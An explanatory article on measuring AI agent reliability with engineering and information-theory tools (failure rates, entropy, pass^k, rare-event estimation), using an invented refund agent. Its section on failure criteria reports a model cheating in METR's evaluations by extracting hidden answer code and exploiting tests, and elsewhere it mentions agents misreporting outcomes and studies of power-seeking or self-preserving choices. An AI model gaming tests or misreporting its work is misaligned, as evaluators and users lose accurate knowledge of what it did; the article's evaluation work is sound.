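# Information-theoretic and reliability measures for AI agents

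## Agent runs, failures and information

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Firms use agents to write code, search the web and answer customers, often without anyone checking each action. Researchers want to describe how an agent operates as well as whether it can do a given task, so they have borrowed measures from two older fields. Reliability engineering, which is used for aircraft, power plants and electronics, measures how often and how soon a system fails. Information theory, which engineers developed to analyse communication channels, measures uncertainty and how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Both kinds of measure are calculated from a record of what the agent did and the result.

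### One refund, step by step

Take a customer-service agent that issues refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. The model receives her message along with the shop's instructions and a list of tools. It picks an action, the software carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks again. One such cycle of action and result is a *step*. The steps from the customer's request to the end of the attempt make up a *run*, and the recorded sequence of steps, with the outcome where someone knows it, is a *trace*. An invented trace of a good run looks like this:

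| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | One kettle, 84 dollars, delivered six days ago |
| 2 | Verify the customer's identity | Details match |
| 3 | Fetch the refund policy | Full refund for damaged goods within 30 days |
| 4 | Issue a refund of 84 dollars | Payment accepted |
| 5 | Send a confirmation | Message delivered |

Terminology varies between sources. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI developer Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and treats transcript, trace and trajectory as synonyms. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) call the software around the model its "harness". The harness runs the loop, dispatches tool calls and manages what information the model receives at each step. For measurement purposes, rewriting the instructions or adding a tool creates a different agent, even if the model stays the same.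 Wiedmann and colleagues varied five settings of an agent on four scientific tasks. In their main experiments, the information they gave the agent mattered more than the size of the model or the time allowed.

An agent can produce different traces when it is sent the same request twice. About 54% of the variance in scores in those experiments came from repeating an identical configuration. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a pattern that is easier to miss, in which two runs call the same tools in the same order but fill in different values. For example, a refund agent might reach step 4 every time but pay 84 dollars in one run and 79 in the next. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a language model normally draws its words at random from a probability distribution. But in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned that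 randomness off wherever the provider allowed it, ran every task five times, and still found outcomes that changed from run to run. They point to sources such as rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

A *failure* is a run or step that does not meet a stated requirement, and choosing that requirement takes care. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent claims at the end of a run from the outcome, which is the actual state of the world. For example, an agent may tell a customer that her refund is on its way when the payment system contains no refund. Anthropic's example test for a refund agent checks the final status of the ticket and the refund. It also checks whether the agent verified identity, kept the amount within a limit of 100, finished within ten turns and showed empathy.

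Suppose the agent skips step 2 because the customer has volunteered her order number, and she really is the buyer. The run passes if judged by its outcome but fails if judged by its procedure. Rabanser and colleagues discuss nearly the same case at an airline and count the violation, because a stranger who guessed a booking reference could get through the same gap. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, go further and treat a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. They also treat a handover to a human as a success when the agent has detected that its own reasoning is incomplete. Under that rule an agent could pass half its cases to staff and keep a clean record, which a shop paying for automation might not accept. A test can also count a good result as a failure. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding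 a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Failure counts are therefore of little use for comparison unless they are reported with the requirement that defines a failure.

### What one success rate leaves out

Suppose two refund agents each succeed in 55% of their runs. The first handles 11 out of 20 kinds of request perfectly and always fails on the other nine. The second succeeds a little over half the time on every kind. The shop can send the first agent's nine failing kinds to its staff, but it can't sort requests this way for the second agent because any of them might go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on two. Customers in identical circumstances would get different answers, and the company would risk its reputation and possibly a lawsuit.

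Agents with equal success rates can also differ in when they fail. One might fail at the identity check in 45% of its runs, before any money has moved. Another might pay the customer and then close the wrong ticket, so somebody has to work out which changes to undo.

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in how much damage their failures do. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents, both at 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

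An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so perfect accuracy would make separate reliability measures unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that current agents are not close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that accuracy rose while reliability improved only slightly. The size of the gap between those gains should be treated with some caution, because they designed the composite reliability score themselves and one of their two benchmarks had just 26 usable tasks, but the two agents at 55% differ regardless.

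### The classical definition of reliability

Engineers use "reliability" in a narrower sense than in everyday speech. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. A companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015), defines the measure as the probability of doing so. Engineers write this probability as R(t) when the interval starts at zero, and they also call it the survival function because it gives the chance that the item is still working at t.

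The period can be measured in units other than clock time. Electropedia allows operating cycles or distance, provided that the unit is clear, and Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls for AI systems. It can also be measured in steps. Suppose both 55% agents take ten steps per run, but one agent's failures all occur at step 2 and the other's at step 9. Then R(10), the ordinary success rate, is 0.55 for both, but R(5) is 0.55 for the agent that fails early and 1.00 for the one that fails late.

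Researchers disagree about whether the definition suits agents. It assumes an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of demands (the *operational profile*) and a bounded set of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are currently ill-defined for agents built on language models, which may encounter arbitrary web pages and instructions while the software and users around them keep changing. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, keep the standard wording but broaden "intended function" to include reasoning, planning and adapting in open-ended settings. Pan and colleagues are more confident in the old methods. They want every claim to include a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence for the exact configuration in use, and they want engineers to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt or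 tool changes.

These positions are closer than they sound, since Rabanser and colleagues also want formal definitions eventually and offer their metrics as a first step towards them. Whether the classical definition can be applied depends largely on the agent. An agent that handles refunds has a narrow function, logs of customer requests and a fixed set of tools, so a shop can specify every term in the definition. For an agent that runs any errand on the open web, nobody can yet list the demands, so a value of R(t) would rest on a guess about them.

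### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Information theory deals with variables whose values are uncertain, such as the result of a coin toss. The *entropy* of a variable X is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

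*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

A bag holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. One coin, X, is drawn at random and tossed, giving the result Y. Someone who sees that X is the fair coin still has 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, and someone who sees that X is the two-headed coin has none, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits.

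*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

For someone who has not looked at the coin, heads has probability 0.75, so H(Y) is 0.811 bits. Looking at the coin removes 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of uncertainty about the toss. The quantity is symmetric, so seeing the toss removes the same amount of uncertainty about which coin it was. It is zero when the two variables are independent. It measures association, not cause. For example, two thermometers on the same wall share much information, though neither affects the other.

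### Four tasks, five runs each

The same arithmetic describes an agent if the task takes the place of the coin and the outcome of a run takes the place of the toss. In the invented data set below, the refund agent attempts each of four tasks five times. A run succeeds if the payment system shows the correct refund at the end.

| Task | Successes in 5 runs | Success rate | Entropy of the outcome (bits) |
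|---|---|---|---|
| A: damaged item, full refund | 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B: one item from a larger order | 4 | 0.80 | 0.722 |
| C: order paid partly by gift card | 2 | 0.40 | 0.971 |
| D: late return that qualifies for an exception | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| All four together | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.993 |

A reliability engineer reads off 9 failures in 20 runs. The entropy calculation begins with the same counts. For someone who does not know which task the agent is working on, success has a probability of 0.55, and the outcome entropy is

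−(0.55 × log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 × log₂ 0.45) = 0.993 bits,

almost as uncertain as a fair coin. For someone who knows the task, the average is (0 + 0.722 + 0.971 + 0) / 4 = 0.423 bits. The difference, 0.570 bits, is the mutual information between task and outcome. So the task accounts for about 57% of the uncertainty, and the rest is variation between runs of tasks B and C. The two agents at 55% mark the extremes. If its 20 kinds of request are equally common, knowing the kind removes all 0.993 bits for the agent with fixed failures. For the agent that is erratic on everything it removes none.

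These are plug-in estimates, which treat observed frequencies as true probabilities, and with five runs per task they can be far from the true values. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on task D would fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). A zero can also come from a broken task, which Anthropic says is the usual cause when a frontier model scores 0% over many trials.

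Variance splits in the same way. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the 20 outcomes have a variance of 0.2475, of which 0.1475 (60%) lies between tasks and 0.10 within them. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose reporting the between-task share, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, next to accuracy. In their example, two evaluations both have 73% accuracy but correlations of 0.66 and 0.30, so results on the same task are much less predictable in the second. They also ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for assistants with tools. On its hardest level, GPT-4o with search scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.304, so roughly 70% of the variance came from chance differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 with search scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.629.

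Mustahsan and colleagues warn that a low correlation can also mean that the tasks are too alike in difficulty. The entropy split has the same weakness, because it depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent. If 70% of real requests resemble task A and 10% resemble each of the others, the success rate rises to 0.82, the outcome entropy falls to 0.680 bits and the part explained by the task falls to 0.511 bits, even though the agent has not changed.

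Entropy also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Tasks A and D both have an entropy of zero, though the agent always succeeds at one and always fails at the other, and a wrong refund of two dollars counts the same as one of two thousand. Low entropy is good only when the success rate is high. A shop deciding how far to trust its agent would need to answer several questions, each with different measures.

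| Question | Measures | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it fail? | Failure rate: failures per unit of exposure, such as runs, steps or hours | Wrong refunds per thousand requests |
| How variably does it behave? | pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed; entropy of actions and answers | Whether the same request gets the same decision |
| How long can it keep going? | Hazard, the chance of failing in the next unit of exposure given no failure so far; time horizon, the task length at which success falls to a stated rate | Whether long, tangled disputes go wrong more than simple returns |
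| With what influence? | Mutual information between its actions and what happens next | How far its choices shape the customer's reply and the state of the account |
| With how much help? | Frequency of human intervention; results with and without human input | Share of refunds that staff approve or correct |

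## Failure rates and time between failures

Suppose the refund agent has been open to customers for 1,000 hours and has handled 40,000 requests. It paid the wrong amount 60 times. It stopped answering altogether three times, and staff took two hours to restore it each time. A reliability engineer can calculate five standard measures from this log.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Failures divided by exposure | 0.003 outages per hour, or 0.06 wrong refunds per hour |
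| Mean time between failures | Exposure divided by failures | 333 hours between outages, or 17 hours between wrong refunds |
| Probability of failure on demand | Failed requests divided by all requests | 60 / 40,000 = 0.0015 |
| Mean time to repair | Total repair time divided by repairs | 6 / 3 = 2 hours |
| Availability | Working time divided by working time plus repair time | 1,000 / 1,006 = 99.4% |

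Engineers use probability of failure on demand for equipment that runs only when needed, such as a reactor's shutdown system. The measure also suits an agent that acts only when a customer contacts it.

If a system has a constant failure rate λ, its chance of operating for t hours without a failure is R(t) = e^(−λt). A system with a mean time between failures of 333 hours therefore has a chance of e^(−1), or 37%, of running for 333 hours without a failure. People often misread the mean time between failures as a period that the system will normally survive.

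Repair time can mean several things for an agent. Restarting the service may take minutes, while recovering a wrong payment may take days. Correcting the cause may mean rewriting the instructions or replacing the model. Pan and colleagues count retraining and tighter permissions as repairs. They also ask how long a failure goes undetected, which matters because a wrong refund can go unnoticed in the accounts for weeks.

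An availability of 99.4% does not reflect the 60 wrong refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave availability out of their reliability measures, arguing that uptime and repair time depend on the servers and software that deliver the model, not on how the agent behaves. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) similarly assume reliable infrastructure so that they can study the failures that come from the agent itself.

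That is sensible for comparing agents, but whether a tool fault makes a run fail can depend on the agent. When a payment tool times out, one agent may try again and keep the customer waiting a minute longer, while another gives up and the run fails. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by injecting faults with a probability of 0.2, and found that most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. A shop still needs the availability figure, because customers can't get a refund from an agent they can't reach.

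### How the failure criterion changes the result

The mean time between failures in the log is 333 hours if a failure means an outage, or 17 hours if it means a wrong refund. Disagreement over what counts as success can matter about as much. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in June while estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR has to score each run as a success or a failure.

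In some runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

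| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest, even though all three use the same traces. The middle estimate is highly uncertain because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

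A simple failure rate would vary less with how cheating is counted. Suppose an agent has 60 honest successes, 25 ordinary failures and 15 runs with cheating. Its failure rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 25% if it counts as success, and 29% (25 out of 85) if the tester discards those runs. A firm that wants to leave the agent unsupervised should use the 40%, because in the 15 cheating runs it would have paid for work that the agent did not do. Someone asking what the model is capable of has a better case for discarding those runs, since they are weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model.

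### Exposure and the operational profile

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of operation. Pan and colleagues show how counts and rates can differ, using records of disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, from companies that tested self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most disengagements, with 224, while Zoox had 58, but Waymo had driven much further. Per 1,000 miles, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many. Collections of AI incident reports usually don't include the amount of operation, so Pan and colleagues refuse to calculate rates from them.

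The choice of unit can also make an agent's failure rate misleading. The refund agent takes five steps per request, so its 60 wrong refunds are a rate of 0.0003 per step. If the developers split each step in two, the rate per step halves, although customers receive just as many wrong refunds. A rate per hour of clock time depends on how many requests arrive. With a probability of failure on demand of 0.0015, the agent makes a wrong refund about every 17 hours at 40 requests an hour, but every 100 minutes during a sale that brings 400 requests an hour. Runs are usually the best unit for an agent that answers requests, if the requests are similar in size. For an agent that works on one project for days, hours of human task time would be fairer.

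An agent's overall failure rate depends on the operational profile. It is the sum of w × p over all kinds of request, where w is the fraction of requests of that kind and p is the probability that the agent fails on one. Suppose the agent fails on 60% of orders paid partly by gift card and on 1% of everything else. If gift-card orders make up 2% of requests, the overall rate is 2.2%. If they rise to 12% after Christmas, it becomes 8.1%. A test set with the wrong share of gift-card orders would give a precise but wrong estimate of the shop's failure rate.

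Rabanser and colleagues call an agent's operational profile open-ended, which means the sum has no fixed weights w. Flehmig and colleagues, working from the engineering of safety-critical plants, reach a similar view. They regard testing before release as a snapshot of a changing environment and identify unpredictable surroundings as the main threat to reliability in operation. A shop can partly address this by taking its weights from recent requests and recalculating them each month, but it will still have no failure probability for a kind of request it has never received.

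### What three failures can show, or none

Three outages are few enough that luck could have produced them at quite different true rates. If outages happen independently at a constant rate λ, the number in 1,000 hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = 1,000λ:

P(k outages) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

To find a lower bound on the mean time between outages, raise μ until three or fewer outages would occur only 5% of the time. This happens at μ = 7.75:

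e^(−7.75) × (1 + 7.75 + 7.75²/2 + 7.75³/6) ≈ 0.05

So the one-sided 95% lower bound is 1,000 / 7.75, or about 129 hours. Lowering μ until three or more outages would occur only 5% of the time gives an upper bound of about 1,220 hours. The log is therefore consistent with an agent that goes down anywhere from every five days to every seven weeks.

A record with no failures also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the agent fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,400 runs if one of them fails.

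An agent that meets the target can easily fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. It would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 134,000 to have an 80% chance.

These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant, because otherwise 1,000 hours of one agent would not give the same evidence as ten hours of each of 100 agents. The assumption is wrong if the risk changes during a task, or if the provider replaces the model during the measurement period. The calculations also assume that someone notices every failure, which is often untrue of records from ordinary use.

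Running the same requests repeatedly can violate the independence assumption. Suppose that one request in every thousand is of a kind that the agent always gets wrong, so its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The testers write 500 different requests and run each one 60 times. There is a 61% chance (0.999^500) that none of the 500 is of that kind, in which case the testers would record 30,000 clean runs and claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is ten times that limit. Testers need new requests to find the kinds that the agent can't do, because repeating a request only shows how much the agent varies on it.

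Failures also cluster. In a Poisson process, the variance of the monthly counts equals their mean, but in the Californian data Pan and colleagues found a variance about twice the mean for Waymo and three times the mean for Pony AI. Waymo's disengagements per mile appeared to be falling by about 2% a month with the ordinary Poisson error, but they could not distinguish this trend from zero after widening the error to allow for the extra variance. An agent's failures would probably cluster too, since one faulty tool or bad update affects every run until someone fixes it.

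### Why testing can't reach very low rates

Thirty thousand runs are affordable for software. If each run costs 50 cents and lasts ten minutes, the test costs 15,000 dollars, and 100 copies of the agent finish it in about two days. But the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the target failure rate. Aviation authorities aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing for that would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one copy or 342 years for a thousand copies.

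Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered whether fault tolerance could avoid the problem by having several teams write separate versions of a program, so that the system keeps working when one version fails. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together far less often. But nobody can confirm that independence at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

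In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted that software might meet an extreme requirement without anyone being able to demonstrate that it does. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they traced the paper to requirements that some safety-critical systems have fewer than 10^(−9) failures per hour.

A Bayesian calculation shows how slowly clean operation builds confidence. Take someone who begins with no view about the rate, treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, their probability density for λ is t e^(−λt), and the chance of another t clean hours is

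∫ t e^(−λt) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2.

A year without failures gives even odds of a second such year, and nothing like assurance for the next thousand.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the corresponding calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, taking around 400 years.

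A shop may never need such figures, because a wrong refund does far less harm than a plane crash, but the developer of a widely used model might. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a future in which more than a billion people run agents continuously. With a billion runs a day and a failure probability of one in a billion per run, the expected number of failures is one a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about current models, which have enough users for some to encounter behaviour that developers never saw in testing.

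### Evidence beyond clean runs

Engineers kept quantifying software reliability after 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes an awkward compromise in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. One part highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at the most demanding safety level, while another accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. He worried that if standards leave it out, developers who only follow the standards will miss chances to reduce risk. His position seems right for a shop that wants fewer than 1 wrong refund in 10,000, but reliability becomes hard to demonstrate when the target failure rate is several orders of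 magnitude lower.

Testers also know things that a count of clean runs leaves out. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such prior evidence with test results while assuming as little as possible. Suppose a separate program checks every payment against the order, and for that reason the engineers are 90% confident that the agent pays wrongly in at most 1 run in 100,000. They want 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The method takes the most pessimistic view consistent with their 90%. It places all of that probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 10,000. After n clean runs, their confidence in the target is

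0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^n].

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 runs, compared with 30,000 for the plain test, though "95%" means something slightly different in each case. If the engineers begin with only 50% confidence, they need about 32,700 runs, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing needed. Extreme targets are still impractical to test. With both rates 100,000 times lower and the same 90% confidence, the engineers would need 830 million clean runs. The result also depends on whether they can defend the 90%. A hard limit in the payment software would be a good reason for it, but the agent's performance before its last update is weak evidence.

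Another approach is to learn more from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, replaced the pass or fail result with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. When that behaviour is the output of a specific piece of text, they can calculate this chance directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. A query that has never produced the behaviour may turn out to have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

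Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that the score ψ = −log(−log Q(n)) is approximately linear in log n when n is large. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it to larger n. Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^(−8) and the worst in 1,000 has 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in n, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^(−4.5), and the worst in 100,000 will have about 10^(−3.4), or 1 in 2,400.

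To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions from a model for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind of error, and these occurred in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

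An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which would make the estimates useless for setting an insurance premium. They may still help a developer see that failures are likely at scale, whereas 1,000 responses without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Jones and colleagues also tested whether instructions that set up a model for different jobs would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. Their probability estimates were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the actions were answers to multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently in an open task. They tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so the method needs an operational profile as much as simple counting does.

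Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare failures by sampling from a distribution in which they are more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, draws responses from it, and weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. If one in ten responses from the unsafe version is harmful, and those harmful responses have an average weight of one in a million, the original model's rate is about one in 10 million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes a third approach, breaking the rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, a probability of 10^(−9) is the product of nine stages with a probability of 0.1 each, and testers can measure each stage with a modest sample.

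These techniques are promising for single responses but harder to apply to an agent's run. The weight of a 50-step run is the product of the ratios from all 50 steps, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Testers also usually can't get an agent's probability of failure from one calculation, because it depends on what the tools and customers send back. They would have to repeat whole runs, which brings back much of the work they hoped to avoid.

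### When developers fix what they find

The calculations so far treat the agent as fixed, whereas developers normally correct the failures that testing reveals. Reliability growth models forecast how fast the failure rate will fall as they do so. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, sets out one of the best known, the Goel-Okumoto model. It assumes that the software starts with an expected number of faults, a, and that testers find them at a rate proportional to the number still hidden. Developers remove each fault at once and add no new ones. If m(t) is the expected number found after an amount of testing t, then

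m′(t) = b(a − m(t)), which gives m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The constant b is the rate at which testing finds each remaining fault. An agent with 40 faults and b = 0.05 per thousand runs starts out failing twice per thousand runs. After 20,000 runs, testers have found about 25 faults, 15 remain, and the failure rate has fallen to 0.74 per thousand. Under the model, the rate will reach 0.1 per thousand after about 60,000 runs.

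Yim tried to fit simple distributions of this kind to seven years of outages at machine learning services that support billions of devices, but they estimated the outages poorly. Developers updated the software continually, adding faults as well as removing them, so the total number of faults was never fixed. In the last three years, 18.6% of outages had a cause connected with experiments, 11.3% with data and 9.0% with migrations. The breakdown is incomplete because fewer than half of the outages had any of the eight causes that Yim used, but these causes do not obviously point to faults present in the code from the start.

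Agents fit the assumptions even less well. When a provider replaces the model, the values of a and b still describe the old system. If the shop starts selling gift bundles, the agent can fail in new ways even though nobody has changed the software. Adding an instruction about gift cards may change how the agent handles late returns. Some failures also have no fault to remove in the usual sense. If the model writes 79 dollars instead of 84 once in 2,000 runs, there may be no faulty line of code to fix. A variant of the growth model allows for imperfect repairs, but it still assumes an initial stock of faults that shrinks.

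Researchers can measure improvement without assuming a stock of hidden faults. In the Californian data, for example, Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, and both trends remained after the correction for clustering. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change of model, policy or permissions as a repair, recording the version, and comparing failure rates before and after. They would apply the same rule to a system that modifies itself.

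Each version then needs its own evidence. At 40 requests an hour, the shop handles 6,720 a week. If its developers change the agent every Monday, even a week without failures supports only a claim of fewer than about 1 failure in 2,200 runs. They could reuse evidence from the previous version only if they had reason to think the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. Butler and Finelli also examined growth models and concluded that these models do not remove the need for excessive testing when the target failure rate is extremely low.

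### Counting severe failures separately

A failure rate, like entropy, ignores how much damage each failure does. A severity-weighted rate adds up the severity of the failures, instead of their number, and divides by exposure. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score this way. A language model looks for broken rules in each trace and grades them as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). The worst violation sets the grade for the task, and the score is

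1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation).

Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in 40 of 1,000 runs and another commits a high-severity violation in 10. Both score 0.99 because the scale treats a high-severity violation as exactly four times as bad as a low-severity one, regardless of the actual harm. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average would hide the catastrophic harm caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

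Replacing the grades with money solves the problem of scale but makes the average hard to estimate. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 failures cost 20 dollars and one costs 500,000. The average is 520 dollars. A shop that has seen 100 failures has a 90% chance of having missed the expensive one, and would then estimate the average at 20 dollars, 26 times too low. More data helps in this example because the largest loss is fixed, but it hardly helps with some heavy-tailed distributions. If the chance that a loss exceeds x dollars is (10/x)^1.1, for x above 10, the median loss is 19 dollars and the mean is 110. If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the sample average does not converge.

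Pan and colleagues describe heavy-tailed severity as common among agents, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. This is plausible, since the same permission that lets an agent delete a temporary file may let it delete a business's records. But they point out that no field repository yet links agents' failures to their exposure and operating conditions, so there is little data for estimating the tail.

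A shop can avoid estimating the tail by setting a target for each class of failure, as aviation regulators do. It might accept a small error in one refund in 200 and a payment to the wrong person in one request in 100,000. A few thousand runs are enough to check the first target. Checking the second would take 300,000 runs without a misdirected payment, so it may be cheaper to limit the loss by capping what the agent can pay without approval.

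## Consistency across repeated runs

The refund agent succeeds in 55% of its runs overall, but in the invented data it succeeded in every run on a damaged item and in none on a late return. Two measures describe an agent's results over repeated attempts at the same task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k*, read as "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. If independent runs of a task each succeed with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its pass^k is p^k. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

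The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on how much harm failed attempts do. A programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, run automatic checks on each and keep one that works, so pass@10 is the relevant measure. A shop can't undo wrong refunds so easily. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on serving simulated airline and shop customers, introduced pass^k for this kind of work.

Testers don't know p, only that c out of n runs succeeded. They could put c/n into the formulas, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this underestimates pass@k. It also overestimates pass^k. The unbiased estimates are

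pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes, the first formula takes every possible set of k recorded runs and finds the share that contain a success. The second finds the share that contain nothing else.

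| Task | Successes in 5 runs | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: damaged item | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: one item from a larger order | 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C: part gift card | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| D: late return | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.675 | 0.425 |

Task C has ten possible pairs of runs. Three pairs contain two failures and one contains two successes, which gives 0.7 and 0.1.

Squaring the overall success rate gives 0.303, well below the pass^2 of 0.425, because the tasks differ in difficulty. If the first run of a task succeeds, the task is probably easy, so the second run will probably succeed too. If p is a task's success probability, the average of p² is the square of the average p plus the variance of p between tasks. The between-task variance calculated earlier was 0.1475, of which luck in five runs accounts for an expected 0.025. The remaining 0.1225 is the gap between 0.425 and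 0.303. pass@2 is also 0.1225 below the 0.798 it would be if every task had a 55% success rate.

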